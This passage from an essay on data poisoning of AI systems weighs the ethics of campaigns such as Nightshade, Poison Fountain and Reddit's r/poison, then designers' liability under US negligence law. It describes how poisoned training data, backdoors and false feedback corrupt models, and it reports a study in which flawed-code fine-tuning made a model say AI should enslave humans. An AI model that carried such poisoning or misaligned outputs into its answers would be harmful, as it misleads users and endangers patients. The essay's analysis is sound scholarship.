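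Poisoning that fails Rawls's test may still be justified. The philosopher Candice Delmas argues in *A Duty to Resist* (2018) that covert and even destructive law-breaking, though not civil, can be justified against serious injustice. People who hid fugitive slaves in the United States acted in secret, and hardly anyone now thinks they should have given notice and waited for arrest. Accepting punishment is also a lot to demand as proof of sincerity, since a poisoner in the United States could face years in prison if a court accepted the argument under the CFAA. Delmas's argument helps defend Poison Fountain's secrecy, but Poison Fountain still has to show that it opposes a serious wrong and that what it does to other people is proportionate.

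### The ethics of obfuscation

Finn Brunton and Helen Nissenbaum, two scholars of technology, offer a defence that does not require publicity. Their book *Obfuscation* (2015) is about people who add confusing or misleading information to interfere with surveillance and data collection. One example is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that Nissenbaum helped to create. It sends search engines invented queries to make the user's real ones harder to pick out. Companies know far more about their users than users know about them, and most people cannot realistically refuse to deal with them. Brunton and Nissenbaum argue that adding noise is one of the few protections users have left.

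They take several objections seriously, including that obfuscation is dishonest, wastes resources and pollutes data that others need. In their view, the answers depend on whether the aim is legitimate, whether a method with fewer of these drawbacks would work, and whether the company was entitled to the data. A company with no good claim to an accurate record of somebody's searches has much less reason to complain about false data than medical researchers who depend on honest answers from patients.

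Others have made similar arguments about AI. Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023), all at Google DeepMind, study "technologies of resistance", which aim to restore control to people subject to data collection and automated decisions. Thomson and Angus, two Australian media scholars, suggest that data poisoning by artists may be best seen as an innovative response to an intrusion on their moral rights.

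Obfuscation only partly covers Nightshade. TrackMeNot mainly obscures a record about its user, whereas Nightshade protects an artist's work by changing what a generator draws for everyone else. Obfuscation hardly covers Poison Fountain, because faulty code doesn't hide anyone's personal information.

Website owners also have a gentler alternative. Schneier's *AI Data Poisoning* describes a service from Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, that lures unauthorised crawlers into a maze of realistic but irrelevant pages. Cloudflare said it based the pages on real scientific facts to avoid spreading misinformation. An owner who only wants to make scraping expensive can use this service instead of planting errors.

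### Bystanders, and whether poisoning works

The Monash scholars themselves raise the most serious difficulty. People trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could add to the harms it is meant to resist. The Montgomery bus boycott, by contrast, did not make the buses unsafe. The scholars' own examples of sabotage show a further problem for Poison Fountain. A hotel guest who gets salt in her coffee tastes it at once and complains to the manager, which is what the workers want. A programmer who accepts code with a subtle logic error may not discover it until the program fails, and even then will not know that anyone was protesting.

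The members of r/poison have a better defense than people who plant subtle errors in code. Chatbots already make mistakes, and an absurd one about rabies may teach people to check what they read, whereas most users never notice subtle errors in code. Someone who asked whether the president was dead could check any newspaper. Even so, the OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning* (2026), a machine-written entry in an incident monitor, lists harm to reputations and to the public interest.

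Poison Fountain may also work against its own goal, because a faulty model is not necessarily a safer one. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to some unrelated questions, including that AI should enslave humans. Faulty code scattered through a huge web scrape may have no such effect, since the further training in that study used only flawed code. But people who fear machine intelligence have reason to find out whether it does before they serve a terabyte of poisoned data a day.

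Other critics doubt that the campaign will have much effect. One commenter in Hacker News' *Poison Fountain* discussion argued that many recent improvements came from reinforcement learning and better methods of running models, which poisoned web pages would not affect. Companies may also manage to filter out the poison. If the campaign achieves nothing, it has no benefit to outweigh even a small harm.

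Its supporters can reply that a few malicious documents may be enough to degrade a model. Research by Anthropic to that effect inspired the project. But this reply makes the objection about bystanders harder to answer, since poison that reliably gets into the finished model will also reach its users.

Shan and colleagues can avoid this difficulty because Nightshade can cost a company money before any user is affected. They argue that a company that has trained on poisoned pictures can do little except go back to an older version of its model. To avoid this, it would have to screen millions or billions of pictures. It might prefer to pay artists for a licence rather than bear either expense. Testing the model before release would also catch much of the damage, since it is obvious when a generator draws cats when asked for dogs. LightShed has probably weakened this argument by making screening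 cheaper, and the argument does not apply to errors that a company's tests would miss.

### Spoiling one's own work and planting falsehoods

An artist who alters her own pictures and a man who publishes false dosing advice both leave something misleading for a scraper, but few people would judge them alike. This is partly because the pictures are hers. She could have kept them off the web, and a company that respects her wishes won't collect them. But the man may own his website too, and the larger difference is what happens to people who rely on the resulting model. Someone who asks an image generator for a dog and gets a cat sees the mistake and loses a few seconds, whereas a patient who gets the wrong dose may not find out until she is ill.

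The Australian Federal Police's *AFP and Monash University poison data to combat AI-generative crime* describes the easiest case to defend, a tool the force is developing with Monash University. It subtly alters pictures to make it much harder for criminals to turn them into deepfakes or child abuse material, so it mainly hinders people who want to misuse the pictures. Nightshade is harder to defend because it can also spoil an image generator for people who have wronged no artist, but the damage is easy to see and rarely dangerous.

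The rabies story was a lie about real people, though too silly for many to act on. Editing Wikipedia, which the Monash scholars mention as a simple way to poison data, does more harm than it may seem to, because the false sentence misleads human readers straight away and a volunteer has to find it. Poison Fountain's organisers would need to show that machine intelligence is as dangerous as they believe and that faulty code makes it less so, and they have offered little evidence for the second claim. Even a good cause does not excuse planting false dosing advice, because the poisoner endangers patients to put pressure on a company.

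## The case that designers must anticipate poisoning

Even when a poisoner is plainly in the wrong, the designer may also be at fault. A hotel that puts no locks on its bedroom doors is careless, even though the burglar commits the theft. On this view, a company whose system learns from strangers should expect some of them to be hostile, and should be held responsible for the harm if it does nothing to guard against them.

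### Why blaming the teachers is not enough

In his post about Tay, Scherer gave three reasons for not placing the blame mainly on the people who teach a system to behave badly. It may be impossible to tell where the system learned something, since it can take in more data than anyone could sift. The behaviour may also come from thousands of small lessons taught by many people, and it might seem unfair to hold any one of them legally responsible. And people may teach a system something bad without meaning to, because it misunderstands them or because they don't know it is learning from them. Scherer mentions the film *Starman*, in which an alien watches a woman drive and concludes that a yellow light means "go very fast".

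His first two grounds for expecting the law to give developers a duty to guard against corruption are about who can pay. The patient harmed by the symptom checker may never find out who sent the false ratings, but she knows which company made the product. That is a reason to seek compensation from the company, but it doesn't show that the company did anything wrong. His point about accidental teaching does more to show fault. A company that learns from the public has to deal with careless ratings anyway, and the same checks would catch some of the malicious ones. A company with no checks at all has been careless, even if it never thought about poisoners.

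Scherer also had some sympathy for designers. The rules of politeness vary between cultures and change over time, so nobody could program them all in advance, and limits on what a system learns may stop it learning good things too. He added that a notice asking people not to send Tay racist tweets would hardly have deterred people doing it on purpose. He offered this as a reason to go easy on designers, but it also supports the case against them, because if outsiders will ignore a warning, any protection has to come from the designer.

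### An additional burden of care

Miller and colleagues similarly conclude that developers of software that learns from the public carry a greater burden of care than other programmers. When a company releases an ordinary program, the code stops changing, and somebody on the team understands it well enough to trace an error to its source. Software that learns from the public keeps changing after release, and its developers usually cannot trace a bad output to anything in particular inside it. Tests before release are therefore a poor guide to how it will behave a month later.

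Miller and colleagues don't accept ignorance as an excuse. They quote their own 2008 paper, in which they argued that not knowing how such a system will eventually behave is itself an ethical lapse, shared by everyone who puts the system to use. A developer who can't predict what a system will do can still keep it away from the public until it has been thoroughly tested in a controlled setting. Miller and colleagues also want developers to control what the system first learns from and to be unusually open about what they don't know. They call for something like the review boards that universities use to approve experiments on people, and think such a board would probably have objected to Tay.

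At the very least, Miller and colleagues argue, Microsoft's staff should have monitored Tay closely during its first day. The public would then have seen none of the abuse, and the attackers would not have known whether they were succeeding. But Tay sent about 100 tweets a minute, so checking each one before it went out would have taken a large team or a much slower chatbot. Miller and colleagues could fairly reply that Microsoft should have released the slower chatbot.

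Their argument is about ethics and applies most clearly to systems that keep learning while people use them. A company that trains a model once on scraped web pages can test the finished version, which then stays the same, but those tests may miss a backdoor.

Some people thought it unfair to blame a bot's maker. Alex Champandard, who works on creative AI, wrote that nobody blames Photoshop for what its users make. Bryson replied in *Bot authoring is not tool building* that each Photoshop user makes something separate, whereas Tay was a single bot that belonged to Microsoft and that many people talked to. If Microsoft had sold a kit for building bots and 4% of customers had built abusive ones, those customers might deserve the blame. The same distinction is useful for poisoning. Someone who trains a private copy of a model on bad data mostly spoils it for themselves, while someone who corrupts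 a shared symptom checker changes the advice that other patients get. Bryson also thought Microsoft should have known better because the established state of the art was already higher, which is close to how a court would put it.

### Poisoning as a security failure

Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate attempts to trick a learning system is as irresponsible as having poor computer security. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, already brings complaints against companies whose security falls well short of good practice, on the theory that this is unfair or deceptive. Those cases have involved conventional hacking that exposed personal data. But poisoning can make a system useless, just as flooding it with traffic can. Companies have less reason to protect themselves against poisoning if the FTC pursues them only over conventional attacks.

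Calo and colleagues suggested that the FTC could create a separate category of unfairness for inadequate resilience to known methods of attacking learning systems. The word "known" limits the duty considerably. A company would have to keep up with published research, but would not be held responsible for failing to stop an attack by a method that nobody had described.

They want courts to be slow to call tricking a machine "hacking" when someone faces prosecution, yet want companies to treat it as a security problem, and they admit these aims may be in tension. They answer that the FTC can demand resilience without deciding whether tricking is hacking. That seems right, because whether a company took enough care is a different question from whether its attacker committed a crime. They leave open how easy a system must be to trick before its maker has acted unfairly.

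The patient could not use this route herself, because private individuals cannot sue under the FTC's statute. To get compensation from the company, she would probably claim negligence, and the court would have to consider what the company could have foreseen.

### Where US courts ask about foreseeability

Abungu (2026) explains in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that US courts examine foreseeability in three elements of a negligence claim (duty, breach and proximate cause) and look for something slightly different in each.

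At the duty stage, a judge decides whether the company had any obligation to take care towards people like the patient. The classic case is *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* (1928), in which a railway guard caused a passenger's package of fireworks to fall and explode, injuring a woman some distance away. New York's highest court held that the railway owed her no duty, because nobody could reasonably have predicted harm to her. The dissenting judge thought that everyone owes a duty of care to people in general, and that a jury should consider foreseeability later, under proximate cause.

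American states still disagree about whether judges should consider foreseeability when deciding if a duty exists. Courts in Arizona and Wisconsin no longer consider it, but those in most states do, and many of them look closely at the particular injury. If the judge finds that injury unforeseeable, the case ends before a jury hears it.

A jury usually decides whether the company breached its duty, which depends on whether it took reasonable care given the likelihood and severity of the harm it could have foreseen and the precautions available to it. The company can be in breach even if it could not have foreseen the exact injury. Abungu borrows an example from the legal scholar Jonathan Cardi, in which two friends drive home equally drunk. One hits a mailbox and the other kills two teenagers, but they are equally negligent because they took the same risk.

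Courts sometimes express the comparison as a formula, which comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. In a version adapted to a single precaution, a company is negligent if it fails to take the precaution when

$$B < (P_0 - P_1) \times L$$

where $B$ is the cost of the precaution, $P_0$ and $P_1$ are the probabilities of harm without and with it, and $L$ is the size of the loss. Suppose that checking the symptom checker's ratings for odd patterns would cost $40,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a harmful attack from 3% to 1%, and that an attack would do $5 million of damage. The checks would save an expected $100,000 a year, so a company that skipped them would be negligent. If they cut the chance by only half a percentage point, the saving would be $25,000 and the company could reasonably do without them. The jury has to judge these probabilities by what the company knew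 or should have known at the time, not by what the attack later revealed.

To decide proximate cause, the jury asks whether the injury was of the same general kind as the risk that made the company's conduct careless. A careless company can still escape liability if the type of injury was unforeseeable, the injury came about through an unexpected chain of events, or the victim was outside the group foreseeably at risk. The company would also argue that the poisoner's act, not the company's carelessness, was the legal cause of the harm.

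### Abungu's argument

Abungu thinks injured people face their greatest obstacles at the duty stage. He is responding to an excuse that AI developers are likely to offer, which is that modern AI systems are so complex that even their builders cannot predict everything they will do. The lawyer Yavar Bathaee has asked how a reasonable person could have foreseen what a system would do if its builders could not.

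The reply begins with the claim that the unpredictability results from developers' own choices. Abungu relies on the computer science idea of abstraction, which means describing a component only by its inputs, its outputs and how the two are related. In an example he takes from Selbst, Venkatasubramanian and Kumar, the engineer of a coffee machine specifies that water and beans go in and coffee comes out, but leaves out where the beans come from. AI developers similarly specify a goal and let the training procedure find a way to reach it. They could use simpler models whose reasoning people can follow, or write more of the decisions into the program themselves, but they usually don't because opaque and autonomous systems tend to be more accurate and more useful.

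Abungu then argues that developers should not escape liability by pointing to unpredictability they accepted for their own benefit. American courts have sometimes reasoned this way about missing evidence. In *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), which he cites, a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard or warning sign, and nobody saw how it happened. A lifeguard would have been a witness, so the California Supreme Court required the owners to prove that their carelessness had not caused the deaths.

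Abungu concludes from this that, at the duty stage, the judge should ask only whether the injury belongs to a broad category, namely personal injury caused by the misuse, misalignment or malfunction of an autonomous agent that the defendant developed. (Misalignment means that a system's behaviour conflicts with what people intended.) Suppose a hospital's scheduling agent wrongly moves a heart patient down the surgery list, and the patient dies. In a state such as New York, where judges examine the facts closely at the duty stage, the developer could argue that nobody would have predicted this particular error and might get the claim dismissed. Under Abungu's rule the claim would go forward, and the jury would decide on breach and proximate cause as it does now.

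Other states would need less reform. Courts in Iowa and Nebraska presume a duty unless policy reasons outweigh it, and Abungu would limit those reasons to extraordinary ones, such as national security. Oregon's courts effectively assume foreseeability at this stage, so he would leave their approach unchanged.

The claim that opacity is a choice is the easiest part of the argument to attack. A simple decision tree can't hold a conversation, so for many products the choice is between an opaque system and no system. Abungu considers the related objection that unpredictability is intrinsic to these models, and answers that developers could still define the boundaries of the problem more carefully, especially when they know the risks. His answer doesn't show that building an opaque model is wrong, but his rule doesn't require that. People can owe a duty of care when doing something acceptable,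 as car makers do.

### How far the argument covers poisoning

Abungu's proposal covers only personal injury, and only agents that can carry out a series of steps by themselves or write and run their own code. If someone poisoned the hospital's scheduling agent, the dead patient's family could rely on the rule. The symptom checker only gives advice, so it probably falls outside. So does the lender's credit-scoring model, because the lender lost money but nobody was hurt. The reasoning behind the rule could apply just as well to the symptom checker, but a court would have to extend the rule.

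His list of categories includes misuse, but his examples are of people who use an agent to do harm, such as designing a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A poisoner instead corrupts an agent that innocent people then use normally. The injury might fit better under malfunction or misalignment, since the agent behaves in a way its developer never intended. With a backdoor, whoever supplies the trigger also misuses the agent. The choice of category would make little difference in court, because a claimant needs to fit only one.

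The argument from choice is weaker for poisoning in one way, because some of the unpredictability comes from a stranger's deliberate act and not from the design alone. But it is stronger in another, because developers often have a choice about data even if they have no good substitute for an opaque model. The company behind the symptom checker could have paid doctors to rate the advice, or read the patients' ratings without training on them automatically. Either would have cost more or slowed improvement, but the company would still have had a product. Instead, it trained on ratings from anyone who sent them. A company building a large language model has less freedom, because it cannot commission trillions of words from people it trusts.

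### Weil and Herbosch on broad categories

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, also favours a broad test, but applies it under proximate cause. According to Abungu, Weil would hold a developer liable if it could reasonably have anticipated the general risk, even if not the specific harm. On this approach, the symptom checker's maker could not rely on the argument, which Microsoft made about Tay, that it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but not this one.

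Weil, however, doesn't think negligence is enough. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of his research, lists the need to prove negligence as one of the main failings of current law. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing the most advanced AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, where the person responsible must pay for injuries even after taking reasonable precautions. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he adds a form of punitive damages, because a company could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe afterwards. Under this kind of strict liability, the patient would not have to show that the company should have expected poisoners or could have stopped them.

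Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees less need for change. He argues that negligence law already requires only that the category of harm be foreseeable, and that the categories are obvious for today's systems because each does a specific job. For example, a medical tool may misread a scan, or a self-driving car may crash. His argument mainly concerns the people and businesses who deploy AI, and he accepts that it may not hold for future systems with general intelligence.

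That qualification already matters for general-purpose models. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that people have started using them as programmers, research assistants and customer service representatives, among other things. A company that supplies such a model may not know what its customers will do with it. A hospital that uses one to schedule operations knows what could go wrong, so Herbosch's argument is stronger against the hospital than against the supplier.

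Herbosch expressly leaves vulnerability to hacking and the safety of datasets out of his article, but his suggestion about product liability could help victims of poisoning more than any test of foreseeability. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, such as broken glass in one bottle of a batch, and the maker is liable for it however careful it was. Herbosch suggests that courts could treat training data as something used in making the product, so that flawed data would be a manufacturing defect. Makers could then be liable for poisoned ratings much as they are for the broken glass.

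Courts have not established that rule, and it would work best for data corrupted before the sale, because the claimant has to show that the defect was there when the product reached the buyer. That may be impossible if the system kept learning afterward. In *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* (2025), Herbosch defends stricter treatment of poor training data on economic grounds. He argues that developers choose the data and the safeguards, so they can generally prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else and can spread the cost through their prices. With poisoning, the poisoner could prevent the harm most cheaply, by leaving the data alone, but the threat of a lawsuit has little effect on someone who doesn't expect to be identified.

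### Whether this is strict liability under another name

If the category of harm is broad enough, almost any injury will seem foreseeable. Critics could say that designers would then be liable whenever somebody got hurt, however careful they had been. Abungu discusses a version of this objection by the legal scholars Dilan Esper and Gregory Keating, who oppose removing foreseeability from the duty stage. They think it is unfair to require people to prevent harm they could not have foreseen, and pointless because people cannot take precautions against something they don't anticipate.

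Abungu replies to the charge of unfairness that courts would still consider foreseeability when deciding breach and proximate cause, so a careful developer could still win. He finds the other charge more persuasive but incomplete. He argues that easier access to compensation is worth having even if it prevents no accidents, and that the prospect of lawsuits might encourage general precautions, such as using more transparent models.

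Ramakrishnan also prefers negligence to strict liability, partly because negligence takes more account of the benefits that AI brings to people other than its makers and customers. But under this version of negligence, a claimant could reach the jury without further evidence that the developer had been careless if a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people were entitled to expect, or acted in a way closely resembling a crime.

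To see how much these rules differ, suppose the symptom checker's maker screened its ratings as carefully as any reasonable company would, but the attacker got past the screening with a method nobody had described. Suppose also that courts would apply each rule to a symptom checker.

| Rule | Would the careful company have to pay the patient? |
|---|---|
| Negligence, with a narrow test at the duty stage | No. The judge might well dismiss the claim |
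| Abungu's broad category at the duty stage | No, but it might have to persuade a jury that it had taken reasonable care |
| Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule | Not if the jury accepted that it had been careful, but she could get to the jury without direct evidence of carelessness |
| Herbosch's manufacturing defect | Yes, if the poisoning happened before the product reached the buyer |
| Weil's strict liability | Yes |

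So Abungu's rule is not strict liability, but under it a company that had done nothing wrong could no longer count on an early dismissal, and might settle to avoid the expense and uncertainty of a trial. The rule would come even closer to strict liability if a court combined his test for duty with Weil's for proximate cause and Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, since the company's only real defence would then be to convince a jury that it had been careful.

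Ramakrishnan also points out that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. An internal report warning that anyone could corrupt the ratings would help the patient's case, so a cautious lawyer might advise the company not to commission one. A broad category reduces the incentive not to investigate at the duty stage, because a company that had never looked into poisoning would owe the duty anyway. That incentive remains at the breach stage, where the jury would still want to know what the company had been told.

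## The case that designers cannot answer for every outsider

A company that takes poisoning seriously can still fail to stop a determined attacker. Someone who sends false ratings to a symptom checker chooses to do so, whereas the company wants the advice to be good. Many people think it is unfair to make the company pay for someone else's deliberate wrong just because nobody can find the culprit.

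American law starts from much the same place. *Intervening Wrongdoing in Tort* (Goldberg and Zipursky, 2009) quotes an Iowa case for the usual rule that a person generally "has no duty to prevent a third person from causing harm to another". The rule has many exceptions, and the legal argument about designers is largely about whether one applies.

### Too many attacks to test, and the cost of learning less

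Suppose a designer wants to know whether anyone could do harm by flipping just five labels in a spam filter's training set of 10,000 emails. The number of ways to choose the five is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{5} \approx 8.3 \times 10^{17}$$

If the designer could retrain and test the filter once a second, trying all of these attacks would take about 26 billion years. That figure excludes every attack that adds new emails or changes the wording of emails.

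No designer can test everything, but the law doesn't require that of other manufacturers either. Car makers, for example, don't crash a car at every possible speed and angle. A designer can also limit how much any five emails affect the filter without knowing which five an attacker would pick. The number of possible attacks is therefore a poor excuse for having no limits, though it is a good excuse for missing one clever combination.

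Limits have a price, though. Suppose that five of the dose adviser's 100 honest reports, which average 10 mg, come from patients who break down the drug unusually fast and need 40 mg. To guard against poisoners, the designer rejects every report above 20 mg. This keeps out false reports of 100 mg, but it also removes those five honest patients, and the recommended dose becomes

$$\frac{100 \times 10 - 5 \times 40}{95} = \frac{800}{95} \approx 8.4 \text{ mg}$$

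The dose falls by 16% even if nobody poisons the data. A more elaborate adviser that fitted the dose to each patient would never learn to account for such people. Delay also does harm. If the symptom checker's maker held every rating for three months while staff reviewed it, the system would be three months late in correcting wrong advice about a new drug.

Rane makes a broader version of this point in *The Foreseeability Paradox*, despite wanting AI developers to do much more to foresee harm. AI systems are useful partly because they do things that people would not think of, as when AlphaGo beat a human champion at the board game Go. A designer who removed everything surprising would remove some of that value. But AlphaGo improved largely by playing against itself, so its success is a better argument for letting systems learn freely than for letting them learn from any outsider.

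### No agreed standard of care

A jury deciding whether a company was careless will want to know what careful companies do. In 2018, Siva Kumar and colleagues found that courts had no industry standards for distinguishing negligent from responsible machine learning development. Their example was a drone that misreads its camera images because of a misleading input, but the same difficulty arises with poisoning.

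They also thought it would be hard to work out which component had failed. The drone maker in their example takes a model published by academic researchers, converts it to run on different software and hosts it on a commercial cloud service. If somebody had poisoned the researchers' data, the drone maker might never have seen the examples that caused the crash.

Software companies have usually escaped liability for attacks by others. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, attributes this to warranty disclaimers, contracts that cap their liability, and limits on how courts apply negligence law to software vendors. Siva Kumar and colleagues warned that this protection might not last, because learning systems can cause new and wider kinds of harm.

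The lack of a standard is a weaker defence than it was in 2018. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology now publishes a taxonomy of attacks that includes poisoning, so a company can hardly claim that nobody had described the danger. It can still argue that a taxonomy doesn't settle how much a reasonable company must spend on precautions. But an industry's inaction doesn't always excuse its members. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for having no working radios to receive storm warnings, although few tugs carried them at the time.

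### When somebody else's crime ends liability

Judges once tended to hold only the last wrongdoer liable. Goldberg and Zipursky illustrate this with a train driver who fails to sound the horn at a crossing. A careless motorist then bumps a stationary car onto the tracks, and the train hits it. Even if the horn would have saved the person in the car, judges following the older approach treated the motorist as the only legal cause. That approach would also excuse almost every designer, because the poisoner acts after the designer has decided what the system will learn from.

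The third and current *Restatement of Torts* rejects that approach. Under section 19, conduct can be careless because it foreseeably "combines with or permits" another person's misconduct. Section 34 applies when another person's act also helped cause the harm, and limits the defendant's liability to harm from "the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious". So a crime doesn't end the designer's liability if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the designer's conduct careless. According to Open Casebook, a collection of free legal textbooks, the previous *Restatement* reached much the same conclusions in different language.

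If the symptom checker's maker was careless not to check the ratings, it was careless because somebody might falsify them, so it can't escape liability by pointing out that somebody did. But the maker isn't liable if an enemy of the patient deliberately gives her ten times the recommended dose, because checking ratings isn't meant to prevent that.

The harm also has to be of the kind that made the conduct risky. In *Di Ponzio v. Riordan*, a New York case cited in the Southern District of New York's *In Re September 11 Litigation* (2003), petrol station attendants let a customer leave his engine running while he filled up. The car rolled backwards and hit someone. The station was not liable, because the reason for turning off the engine is to prevent fires and explosions. Similarly, a designer who carelessly skipped a check for copyrighted text would not be liable for poisoned data that the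 check might have caught by chance.

A Virginia railway case helps designers more. In 1963, the state's supreme court overturned a verdict against a railway after a six-year-old boy threw a switch under a stationary freight train, which derailed when it moved off. Nobody had tampered with the switch before, although the railway had used that type for more than 40 years, and the only protection would have been to post staff at or near every switch. A company that trains a model on millions of web pages could make a similar argument about having to watch every page, provided that attacks on its data were equally rare.

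Under the *Restatement*, when both the designer and the poisoner are at fault, the jury divides the damages between them. In a recent lawsuit over a fatal crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, the company argued that the driver should have prevented the crash, and the jury put about two thirds of the fault on the driver and a third on Tesla. Rane cites the case as one where the jury rejected an attempt to shift the blame, but the attempt partly worked. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, a patient could win against the symptom checker's maker and still go largely uncompensated because nobody could find the poisoner.

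Goldberg and Zipursky think the *Restatement* misdescribes the law. In their view, courts treat carelessly enabling someone else's wrong differently from ordinary carelessness. If a driver leaves the keys in the ignition and a thief steals the car and runs somebody over, about twice as many states reject the victim's claim against the driver as allow it. Courts have also rejected claims against mobile phone makers over distracted drivers, and against a father who co-signed his son's car loan. Steenson (2023) reports that some states have expressly rejected the *Restatement*'s approach to duty.

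Goldberg and Zipursky would allow a claim against the more distant wrongdoer if both parties were careless, as in many road accidents, or if the law treats one as responsible for the other's act, as when they work together. Otherwise, the defendant must have had a special duty to protect the victim or control the wrongdoer. A poisoner acts deliberately and without the company's help, so the patient would probably need to show such a duty.

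She might well succeed. Some courts have held that doctors who fail to warn patients that a medicine may make them drowsy can be liable to people injured on the road. Goldberg and Zipursky explain these decisions by the doctor's expertise and the patient's reliance on it. The patient relied on the symptom checker's maker in a similar way. A stranger whom Tay insulted had not relied on Microsoft for anything, and would have a much weaker claim. (Goldberg and Zipursky object only to lawsuits, and take no position on whether governments should regulate people who make it easier for others to do harm.)

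### Tampering, bombs and hijackings

One precedent is *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), in which a federal court in New York held that manufacturers had no common-law duty to design their products to "anticipate and frustrate criminal tampering". Somebody had put cyanide in capsules of the painkiller Tylenol and returned them to a shop's shelves, and a customer died. The court ruled this way even though the same thing had happened to Tylenol four years before that death.

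The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, relied on that decision in *PA of New York and New Jersey v. Arcadian Corp. et al* (1999). The owner of the World Trade Center had sued the makers of fertiliser that terrorists allegedly used to bomb it in 1993. The owner argued that the makers knew of earlier fertiliser bombs and could have made one of the ingredients impossible to detonate, at little extra cost, with a method free to use since 1985.

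The court upheld the dismissal of the World Trade Center case before trial. It described the bombing as only a remote possibility, and said that knowing about earlier bombs did not make this one objectively foreseeable. It added that the fertiliser became dangerous only after the terrorists altered it, and that their crime broke the chain of causation. Another appeals court had already reached the same result in a case over the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing. One of the three judges in the World Trade Center case agreed with the outcome but warned that it rested largely on a "slender and temporal reed". Further attacks, and makers' failure to use available safeguards, might in time create new duties.

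These cases are most useful to a designer who has given up control of the product. If a company publishes a model and a customer retrains it on poisoned data, the company's position is rather like that of the fertiliser makers. But the company behind the symptom checker kept control of it. That company received the false ratings and ran the training that turned them into bad advice, as if a drug company had taken back opened bottles from the public and resold them.

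Control also mattered in the litigation over the attacks of 11 September 2001. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused to dismiss claims by people on the ground against airlines and airport security companies. Unlike the fertiliser makers, these companies controlled who and what came aboard the aircraft. He also allowed claims to continue against Boeing, whose cockpit doors had allegedly been too easy to force. These were early rulings, and he did not decide whether anyone had been careless.

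Courts are less consistent about misuse by ordinary customers. *When Is Misuse Reasonably Foreseeable?*, published by *In Compliance*, lists cases in which courts found it foreseeable that teenagers would pour cologne on a candle to scent it, but not that somebody would throw a beer bottle at a utility pole. Courts disagreed about whether it was foreseeable that young people would rock vending machines until the machines fell and killed them.

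Claimants have a more promising precedent in *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019). The US Supreme Court held that manufacturers who sold equipment without asbestos could still have a duty to warn of the danger from asbestos parts that others added later. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes that an AI company may likewise be liable for a danger that a third party introduces. The comparison suits poisoning quite well, because a learning system needs data from elsewhere much as that equipment needed extra parts. But *DeVries* was a maritime case about warnings, and the people who added the asbestos were not trying to hurt anyone.

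### Stolen data and hacked products

Data breaches resemble data poisoning more than bombings do, because in both a stranger attacks through a computer system that the defendant runs. According to IAPP, a judge in the litigation over a large breach at the hotel company Marriott found that its technology contractor, Accenture, owed Marriott's customers a duty of care. Accenture had been closely involved in running the security systems that failed. This finding did not settle whether Accenture had been careless.

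Pennsylvania's supreme court ruled the same way in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018). Thieves had stolen employees' personal data from the computers of their employer, a medical centre, and used it to file false tax returns. The court allowed the employees' negligence claim to proceed and rejected the argument that the thieves' crimes relieved the employer of its duty. But the employees had to hand over their data, whereas the patient was free not to use the symptom checker, so her case has to rest more on the company's promise of sound medical advice.

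Courts have given less guidance on hacked products. After researchers took remote control of a moving Jeep in 2015, owners sued the manufacturer. A federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the owners had not shown an injury that entitled them to sue. The court did not decide who should pay if a malicious hacker crashed a car.

### Three descriptions of one attack

As with Tay, the outcome of many of these cases depends on how precisely the court describes what happened. Suppose the five false reports of 100 mg reach the dose adviser over a weekend, and a patient takes too much of the drug. Each description in the table fits the attack.

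| Description | Could the designer have foreseen it? | What could the designer have done about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders will try to corrupt the feedback | Easily, at least since Tay | Reconsider learning from strangers, and look for weaknesses |
| False reports will raise doses | Yes, by working out how extreme reports affect an average | Limit the effect of extreme reports |
| This group will send these five reports this weekend | No | Reject those five reports |

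The more detail a description includes, the less likely it is to come true:

$$P(\text{these five reports}) \le P(\text{false reports raise doses}) \le P(\text{outsiders try to corrupt the feedback})$$

Suppose that the chances in a given year are one in a million, 5% and 50%. The patient's lawyer will say that the company ignored a danger with a 50% chance of occurring, while the company's lawyer will say that nobody could have predicted a one-in-a-million event, and both will be citing correct figures.

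The patient's lawyer can argue that the narrow description would excuse almost everyone. A hotel needs locks even though it can't know which burglar will come or when. Hellerstein reasoned this way in 2003. Terrorists had not flown a hijacked airliner into a building before, but the airlines could have foreseen that a hijacked aircraft might crash and kill people on the ground. New York law didn't require them to predict exactly how. Abungu's broad categories serve the same purpose at the duty stage.

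The company can reply that the broad description is no use to an engineer. If she knows only that outsiders will try to corrupt the feedback, she can't tell whether they will raise doses, lower them, target the over-80s or use a method nobody has invented yet. The description is also open to the same objection as Abungu's categories, that almost any injury would count as foreseeable.

Hellerstein gave a much more detailed description in 2012, when he dismissed a claim against United Airlines over another building that the attacks destroyed. Two of the hijackers had passed through a security checkpoint in Portland, Maine, that United shared with other airlines. As Insurance Journal (2012) reported, he wrote that it was "not within United's range of apprehension" that terrorists would slip through there, fly to Boston, get through another airline's screening, hijack that airline's flight and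 crash it into a tower, whose collapse would bring down a second building. Almost any disaster looks unforeseeable when described in that much detail. But United also won because, as the Southern District of New York's *World Trade Ctr. Props. LLC v. Am. Airlines, Inc* (2012) notes, it had no responsibility for the hijacked flight or for the checkpoints that the hijackers passed through in Boston.

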